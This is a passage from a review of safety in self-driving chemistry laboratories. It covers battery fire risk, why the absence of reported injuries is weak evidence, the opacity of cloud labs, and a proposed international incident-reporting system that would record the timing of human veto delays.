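Munguia-Galeano and colleagues point out that a mobile robot's lithium battery could make a nearby fire more severe. *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024) compares self-driving laboratories with self-driving cars and argues that safety needs more attention as the laboratories take on more kinds of chemistry. It is a perspective article and does not test any safeguards.

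None of the laboratory campaigns in the earlier sections had a reported injury. This is weak evidence of safety, because there have been few such campaigns, most used small quantities, and researchers usually write papers about the ones that worked. An injury is more likely to appear in an employer's records or a regulator's files than in a research paper, and a near miss may not be recorded anywhere. Customers of remote "cloud" laboratories also have trouble inspecting how their samples were handled, according to the review *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories*. The scientist who designed a run may therefore never hear that it nearly caused an accident.

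*Safe-SDL* suggests an international system for reporting incidents, like those in aviation and nuclear power. The reports would need to include what people tried and the timing of each part of the veto delay to be useful for judging human intervention. Even the T2 investigators, who had interviews, debris and 12 laboratory tests, could not establish when the fault began. The ten minutes are counted from a phone call, and the cooling may have been failing for some time before that.
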